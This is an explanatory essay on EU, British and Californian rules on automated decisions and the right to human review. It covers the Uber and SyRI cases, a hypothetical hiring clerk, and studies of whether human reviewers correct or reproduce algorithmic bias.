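Uber was slow to comply with the ruling on deactivations, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In August 2026, the Dutch regulator separately fined Uber €825 million over decisions that, according to the regulator, nobody at Uber had assessed.

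### The question the SyRI court left open

A person's involvement is harder to assess when a program only chooses whom officials will investigate. The Dutch government's SyRI system did this to detect welfare, tax and employment fraud. It linked records from several agencies and compared them with a risk model to find people who might be breaking the rules. Analysts at a government inspectorate examined the matches, and the system then produced a risk report on anyone who seemed worth investigating. The government argued that this was not automated decision-making, because officials would investigate before stopping a benefit or imposing a fine.

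The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI on 5 February 2020. It found that a risk report had no legal effect by itself but did significantly affect a person's private life. But it expressly left open whether the report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. It did not need to decide this because it had found that the legislation breached the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion.

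The answer could depend on which decision a court examines. If a woman's benefit is stopped, an official who visited her home and checked her bank statements probably made that decision. The analysts' work matters more for the earlier decision to investigate her, and a court would want to know whether they ever removed anyone from the list.

The Court of Justice's 2023 SCHUFA ruling strengthens the argument that a risk report can be a decision, because the court held that producing a credit score can count as a decision if somebody else draws strongly on the score. But SCHUFA's customers used its score to refuse loans, whereas a risk report only starts an investigation. A Dutch claimant would still have to persuade a court that being investigated affects her significantly enough.

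### A clerk who approves 200 recommendations a day

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software that scores job applications out of 100 and recommends rejecting any that score below 60. A clerk approves 200 of these recommendations a day. Her screen shows only the score and two buttons, "approve" and "override". Her job description allows her to override any recommendation. If she does nothing else for seven hours, she has about two minutes for each applicant.

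One applicant scores 54 because the software did not recognise his foreign forklift licence. The clerk can't see the licence, so she has no reason to treat him differently from anyone else who scores 54.

| Test | Does her approval count? | Main reason | What follows for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Almost certainly not | She cannot consider the relevant data | It needs an exception under Article 22 |
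| Britain | Almost certainly not | She has nothing to weigh against the score | It must offer the safeguards, including human review |
| California | No | She sees no information beyond the output | It must give notice, and offer an opt-out or appeal unless the hiring exception applies |
| Amsterdam ruling | Probably not | The employer has little evidence that she assessed anything | The same as under the EU guidelines |

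She has formal authority to change the result, which satisfies one element of every test, but that authority is of little use if she can't tell which results are wrong. In the ICO's case study, the manager's rejections counted as automated even though she could at least read the red candidates' answers.

In California, the supermarket would have only a weak argument that the score already reflects everything relevant and leaves no "other information" for the clerk to review. The application is plainly relevant, and it contains the licence that the software missed.

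*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and closer interaction in which the person and the system exchange information repeatedly. The clerk's involvement is the second kind, but it is close to the first because she can't ask the system anything. A recruiter who could ask why the applicant scored 54 would have a much better chance of noticing the forklift licence.

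### How an employer could design around the tests

The supermarket's cheapest response would be to add a tab containing the full application. The clerk would then have access to all the relevant data, but with the same 200 cases to clear, she might never open it. California's rules require her to review and analyse the information, so access alone would not be enough. A regulator could check how often she opened the tab.

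Asking a second clerk to approve each rejection would not help if she saw the same screen as the first. Uber lost in court in Amsterdam despite its requirement for two employees.

The supermarket could also tell the clerk to override 5 per cent of recommendations. She would pick ten applicants a day, more or less at random, and her agreement rate would fall to 95 per cent without her considering any applicant properly. This is another reason not to judge involvement by agreement rate alone.

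Software can now write a plausible paragraph about why an applicant was unsuitable, and a clerk could approve it along with the rejection. The file would then look as if she had assessed the applicant, even if she had not. Records of when she opened and closed each case, and examples of errors she had caught, would be more reliable evidence.

In the EU, the supermarket might instead buy its scores from an outside company and blame the supplier for any automated decision. Even if the supplier were also responsible, as SCHUFA was, the supermarket would still be rejecting applicants without meaningful involvement of its own.

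A genuine fix would cost more. The supermarket would need five clerks instead of one, so that each handled 40 applications a day and had about ten minutes per application. It would also have to show them the applications, teach them how the software goes wrong, and make overriding a recommendation as easy as approving it.

In Britain, the ICO expressly lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every decision or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. The supermarket may prefer to admit that its rejections are automated, because if only four of the day's 200 rejected applicants asked for a review, one clerk could give each of them an hour. The applicant with the forklift licence would benefit if he was one of the four.

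An EU employer has a stronger reason to exaggerate its clerk's role, because the rejections are unlawful if the clerk's involvement is not meaningful and no exception applies. California's SB 947 will give employers a similar reason in dismissal cases, because it forbids them to rely solely on software.

### Recruitment checks in 2027

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board chose automated decision-making in recruitment as the subject of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The action will cover tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. Each national authority decides whether to take part, so an employer's chances of being inspected may depend on where it operates.

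The authorities will look at both the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. The right of access could help to enforce the other. For example, if a supermarket told a rejected applicant that a member of staff had decided his case, an authority could check this by asking to see the employee's screen and the times of her approvals.

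## Does human review improve decisions, and is a right to it justified?

Human reviewers correct some of a machine's mistakes, but they also miss many and add some of their own. They seem to do best when they have time, information beyond the machine's recommendation, and the freedom to look for alternatives. However, most experiments test reviewers who see the same facts as the machine, while many laws promise a review in which the affected person can supply facts the machine lacked. Defenders of the right also give reasons that do not depend on accuracy, such as dignity.

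### Do reviewers catch biased recommendations?

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this on 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers could pay participants according to how well their chosen applicants had performed.

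Some participants chose alone, while others saw an AI model's grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had counted towards it. One model took gender and nationality into account, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. A second, "fair" model ignored both. The researchers warned participants that relying on the first model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. People who chose alone favoured women, whereas those who saw the discriminatory model's grades favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

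Participants often overrode the models' recommendations. Even when a model graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, so overriding the recommendations made their decisions less accurate and did not stop the discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. European Commission researchers led the study, and the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

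Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed AI advice much more closely. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants with no advice or neutral advice chose white and non-white candidates equally often, while those with moderately biased advice reproduced the bias, whichever group it favoured. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions.

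The choice of candidates probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Wilson's candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant picking somebody visibly worse. A reviewer can't detect that kind of bias in a single case, because recommending a white candidate over an equally good Black one is suspicious only if it keeps happening. An auditor who compared hundreds of recommendations could easily see the pattern. A right that applies to one case at a time is therefore a weak protection against discrimination.

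### Reviewers with time and alternatives

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides the best field evidence that people can help. The study covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters handled at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. An AI system suggested candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could use the suggestions, ignore them, or add people by searching the CV database themselves. The search pages hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

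The table shows how likely a woman in the database was to be chosen, relative to a man. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The AI system alone (its top suggestions) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters, from the AI system's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters, by searching without the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters, using both the list and their own searches | 0.854 |

Reviewing the list closed more than a quarter of the gap between women and men, and reviewing it and then searching for other candidates closed about half. These recruiters did much more than approve a recommendation. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, and the group of candidates they examined most closely was also the most balanced.

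The study is limited because recruiters decided when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the rest. Kaya and Bogers also know whom the recruiters contacted but not whom employers hired. A balanced list could in principle contain worse candidates, but people were no less likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced.

Other evidence on whether reviewers can correct a machine is mixed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But it also describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.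 The content of the explanation may matter, since *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations focused on fairness led to fairer parole decisions.

### Officials who nominally decide

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people by "employment potential", and a person's category affected the help they could get. The program was meant only to advise clerks, who would make the final decision. By most accounts, clerks seldom changed the result. An analysis published by HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found that many clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used it as one part of a wider assessment, or adjusted the profile to suit the person.

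AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that jobseekers could neither challenge the result nor demand human intervention, and that the government later decided to scrap the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, also found that the system deprived people of a right of appeal. The Polish case is strong evidence against relying on a clerk's nominal authority, but weaker evidence against a right to review, because the jobseekers had no such right.

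*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests one reason officials defer. According to a Dutch public register, caseworkers have the final say over the recommendations of a program called Avola. A campaigner who took part in the research pointed out that the register does not describe their working conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time, for example, and might have to justify any departure from the recommendation in a report that quality-control staff check. Accepting the recommendation would then take less work than rejecting it.

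In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. The later experiments mostly support his doubts, but the findings on Danish recruiters suggest that some forms of oversight could meet this requirement.

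### When reviewers add errors

A reviewer who overrides a machine may replace a correct decision with a wrong one. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes research in which adding a human made people more willing to use an algorithm but made its decisions less accurate.

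Huq collects similar results from criminal justice. Probation officers who overrode a statistical risk assessment made its predictions less accurate overall. He also cites US federal judges, who gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005. Differences between judges then grew, as did racial disparities, according to some studies. The sentencing example is less convincing, because nobody can check a sentence against a correct answer as they can check a prediction against whether a released prisoner reoffends.

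Simple arithmetic shows why review can do harm even if the reviewer is fairly good. Suppose a program decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly reverses 5 per cent of the correct decisions, or 45 of them. The number of mistakes rises from 100 to 105. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of mistakes the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of correct decisions she spoils, then review reduces errors only if:

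*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*)

If a program gets 10 per cent of decisions wrong, a human reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. This becomes harder as programs improve, because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones that she might reverse.

### Why review on request may work better

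Review on request changes this calculation, because people who complain are more likely to have received a wrong decision. Suppose 100 applicants ask for a review and the program was wrong about 40 of them. The same reviewer would fix 16 of those mistakes and overturn three correct decisions. She might do better if the applicants sent her evidence that the program never had.

Huq discusses a case of this kind that the data scientist Cathy O'Neil first described. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because she had failed an automated background check that gathered data from the web. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found that the check had flagged her by mistake, which an employee who saw only the word "fail" could not have done.

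But Huq doubts that most people who ask for a review will be like Taylor. Wealth, education and confidence also affect who complains, and some people will lie. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deservedly low grades. If they persuade the reviewer, more grades will be wrong. In the loan example, if only 10 of the 100 complaints had merit, the reviewer would correct four mistakes and overturn four or five correct decisions.

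Reversal rates can help show whether human review improves decisions, but they are easy to misread. In the Texas survey of platform workers, nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared, but that does not show how accurate the reviews were. A reversal rate may be high because only people with strong cases appealed, or low because reviewers defer to the machine. A regulator could check accuracy by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

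If the right is meant to catch errors, reviewers must correct more mistakes than they introduce. That seems doubtful for employees who approve recommendations all day, and more plausible for those who consider new evidence from someone with a reason to complain. Studies of reviewers who hear complaints would be more useful to legislators than another experiment on routine approval.

Some organisations instead send humans the cases the model is least certain about. HIIG found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases. But *Unequal Uncertainty* warns that models tend to be less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their data, so applicants from those groups would wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. Its authors think it legally safer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, although they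 do not know whether this would improve decisions.

### Being heard, dignity and someone to answer

People might have good reason to want a human reviewer even if reviewers corrected no errors on balance, because being heard matters to many people whether or not they win. Huq cites research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more likely to obey the law after an official has given them a chance to speak. Other researchers have since challenged that evidence.

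This justifies a right to a *human* decision only if a person can offer something that a machine can't. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. His argument has become stronger since 2020, because a chatbot can now take down somebody's story, ask sensible questions and pass on the answers for a new decision. Defenders of the right could reply that people want to persuade somebody who will understand what the decision means to them. *Better together* similarly treats empathy as part of what human oversight contributes to fairness.

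Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant. If the law sets a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, a driver's good reason for doing 60 doesn't matter, and a human reviewer would have to reject it too. The argument holds for strict rules, but it doesn't cover mistakes about the facts to which a rule applies. Taylor needed somebody to notice that the damaging information was wrong, which required no exception to the housing rules.

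When a rule is too crude, a person may have a claim to be treated as an exception. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes considering how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm a mistake would cause. Under this approach, a bank would owe more individual attention to somebody who might lose her home than to somebody who wanted a higher credit card limit, though that attention wouldn't necessarily have to come from a human.

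The dignity argument does not depend on accuracy. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, accept that automated decisions can in principle be more accurate, faster and fairer than human ones. They still defend the GDPR's restrictions because they believe human dignity should rank above machines and economic efficiency. They quote the constitution of the German state of Bremen, which places the human being above technology and the machine. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision, but they concede that people often review algorithms badly.

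Experiments cannot show whether it is disrespectful for a machine to judge a person, but experience can show whether human judgement is more respectful, and Huq doubts that it always is. An official who spends a minute ranking a welfare claimant, and perhaps dislikes her, may humiliate her more than a program would. This objection is a good one against requiring a human in every case, but much weaker against review on request, because a claimant who would rather not explain her life to a stranger need not ask for it.

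The last reason is that somebody should be answerable for a decision. This must be a person, or at least an organisation, that had real control over the outcome. Naming an employee can have the opposite effect. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* warns that arrangements involving a human often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that the law may then make them a scapegoat. If the Dutch caseworkers really have little time and must defend every disagreement, it would be unfair to blame one of them for accepting a bad recommendation. The managers who set the workload would be more responsible.

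### Would a better machine be enough?

Huq concludes that none of these reasons justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work.

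Huq's proposal covers only decisions by the state, so it would not help a borrower whom a private bank had refused. It is also limited to tasks that suit machines, mainly predictions for which there is plenty of past data. Huq would not let a machine make decisions with a moral component, which excludes much of what courts do. He set that limit for technical reasons, and it is less clear now because language models can discuss moral questions at length.

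Huq mainly argues that reviewing individual cases can distract from fixing the system. If the background check that flagged Taylor often mistakes one person for another, correcting the matching program would help everyone affected, including those who never complain. An employee who corrects one file at a time may leave the fault in place. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, in which legislators add a human to make up for a machine's weakness but overlook the combination's own problems.

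But a better system would not have given Taylor a home that month. Huq replies that an error is not automatically a wrong. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that they will convict some innocent people. He argues that what matters is whether the system Taylor faced was flawed. If its overall error rate was acceptable, she would apparently have no claim under the right he proposes, even though the system was wrong about her.

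The comparison with criminal courts counts against his argument. Courts tolerate some risk of error, but they also let convicted people appeal, and most people would think worse of a court that refused to look at proof of innocence because its overall record was good. A housing agency that knows its information about Taylor is false has a similarly weak excuse for relying on it. This is a reason to correct her case, but it does not show that only a human can do so.

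Courts would also have trouble deciding when a system was good enough. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, 20 per cent of the borrowers it gives a 20 per cent chance of default do default. A model can pass that test for the whole population and fail it for a minority. Huq himself notes that common measures of false positives usually can't all be equal across groups at once. A judge would have to choose between them, and a claimant would probably need an expert to show that the system failed the chosen test, which would cost her much more than asking an employee to check her file.

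In 2020 Huq found no strong evidence that people defer too readily to machine learning systems, but the American hiring experiment now provides some. This strengthens his case against relying on reviewers. It also undermines the idea that organisations can safely trust their staff to notice when a machine goes wrong.

### Has the right already failed?

*The Right to a Human Decision*, a September 2026 paper by the Oxford law professor Adam-Prassl (who has also published as Adams-Prassl), goes further than Huq by judging the right on its record. It considers the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". In a March 2025 note, Adam-Prassl had asked whether the right should exist at all, especially for "high-dimensional" systems, which weigh a great many factors at once. A reviewer can check whether an applicant's income is correct,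 but may not be able to retrace how the system combined it with a thousand other facts.

In the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*, Professor Adam-Prassl says a human in the loop might be "a good start" but often won't work. Adam-Prassl wants people involved "before, after, and above the loop". This could mean, for instance, that workers' representatives examine a system before an employer buys it, and that a regulator can order changes once it is running.

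Defenders of the right can answer that weak enforcement is no argument against it. Lawyers long thought Europe's original rule had almost no practical effect, and the record of a right that companies ignore does not show what would happen if they obeyed it. Enforcement has also become more serious. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, Italy's regulator fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for not providing the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The Dutch fine against Uber in August 2026 was more than 300 times as large.

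This reply is only partly convincing, because fines can force a company to employ reviewers but can't make them notice a biased recommendation, and the experiments suggest that many would not. But letting people contest a decision "after the loop" sounds much like the human review on request that Article 22 already guarantees in some cases. The paper's disagreement with the right's defenders may therefore be smaller than its conclusion suggests.

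*The right to human decision*, another paper from 2026, predicts that the line between human and machine decisions will also become harder to draw as people make decisions jointly with AI. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot to summarise a complaint and draft a reply, which she then signs. She has in some sense considered the complaint, but the applicant may feel that his appeal was just decided by another program.

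### Making organisations prove that review works

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that "human intervention will not work without human governance", and they would hold organisations accountable for whether it works. The GDPR already requires a *data protection impact assessment*, a written study of risks, before high-risk processing. They want organisations to use it to plan human intervention, and then to keep evaluating that intervention for as long as the system runs.

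For instance, a housing agency could test its reviewers by adding files with known mistakes to their normal work. If the reviewers caught two out of 50, the agency would know its safeguard was failing and could give them more time or better information. It could also compare how often they reversed decisions for different groups. These checks would provide the evidence Green demands.

The approach depends on someone checking the assessments. The GDPR does not generally require organisations to publish them, so a refused applicant may never see the one that covers her case. An organisation that writes its own assessment also has an interest in finding that its reviewers do well. Lazcoz and de Hert acknowledge that these assessments have limitations and that human intervention is "not a panacea".

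If the agency's tests showed that its background check confused people with similar names, it could fix the program for future applicants, but Taylor would still need a way to make the agency look at her file again. The agency might even discover the fault through her complaint, since Huq himself accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose problems in a system. If the agency recorded the cause of each successful complaint, it could correct her file and then search for other applicants with the same mistake.
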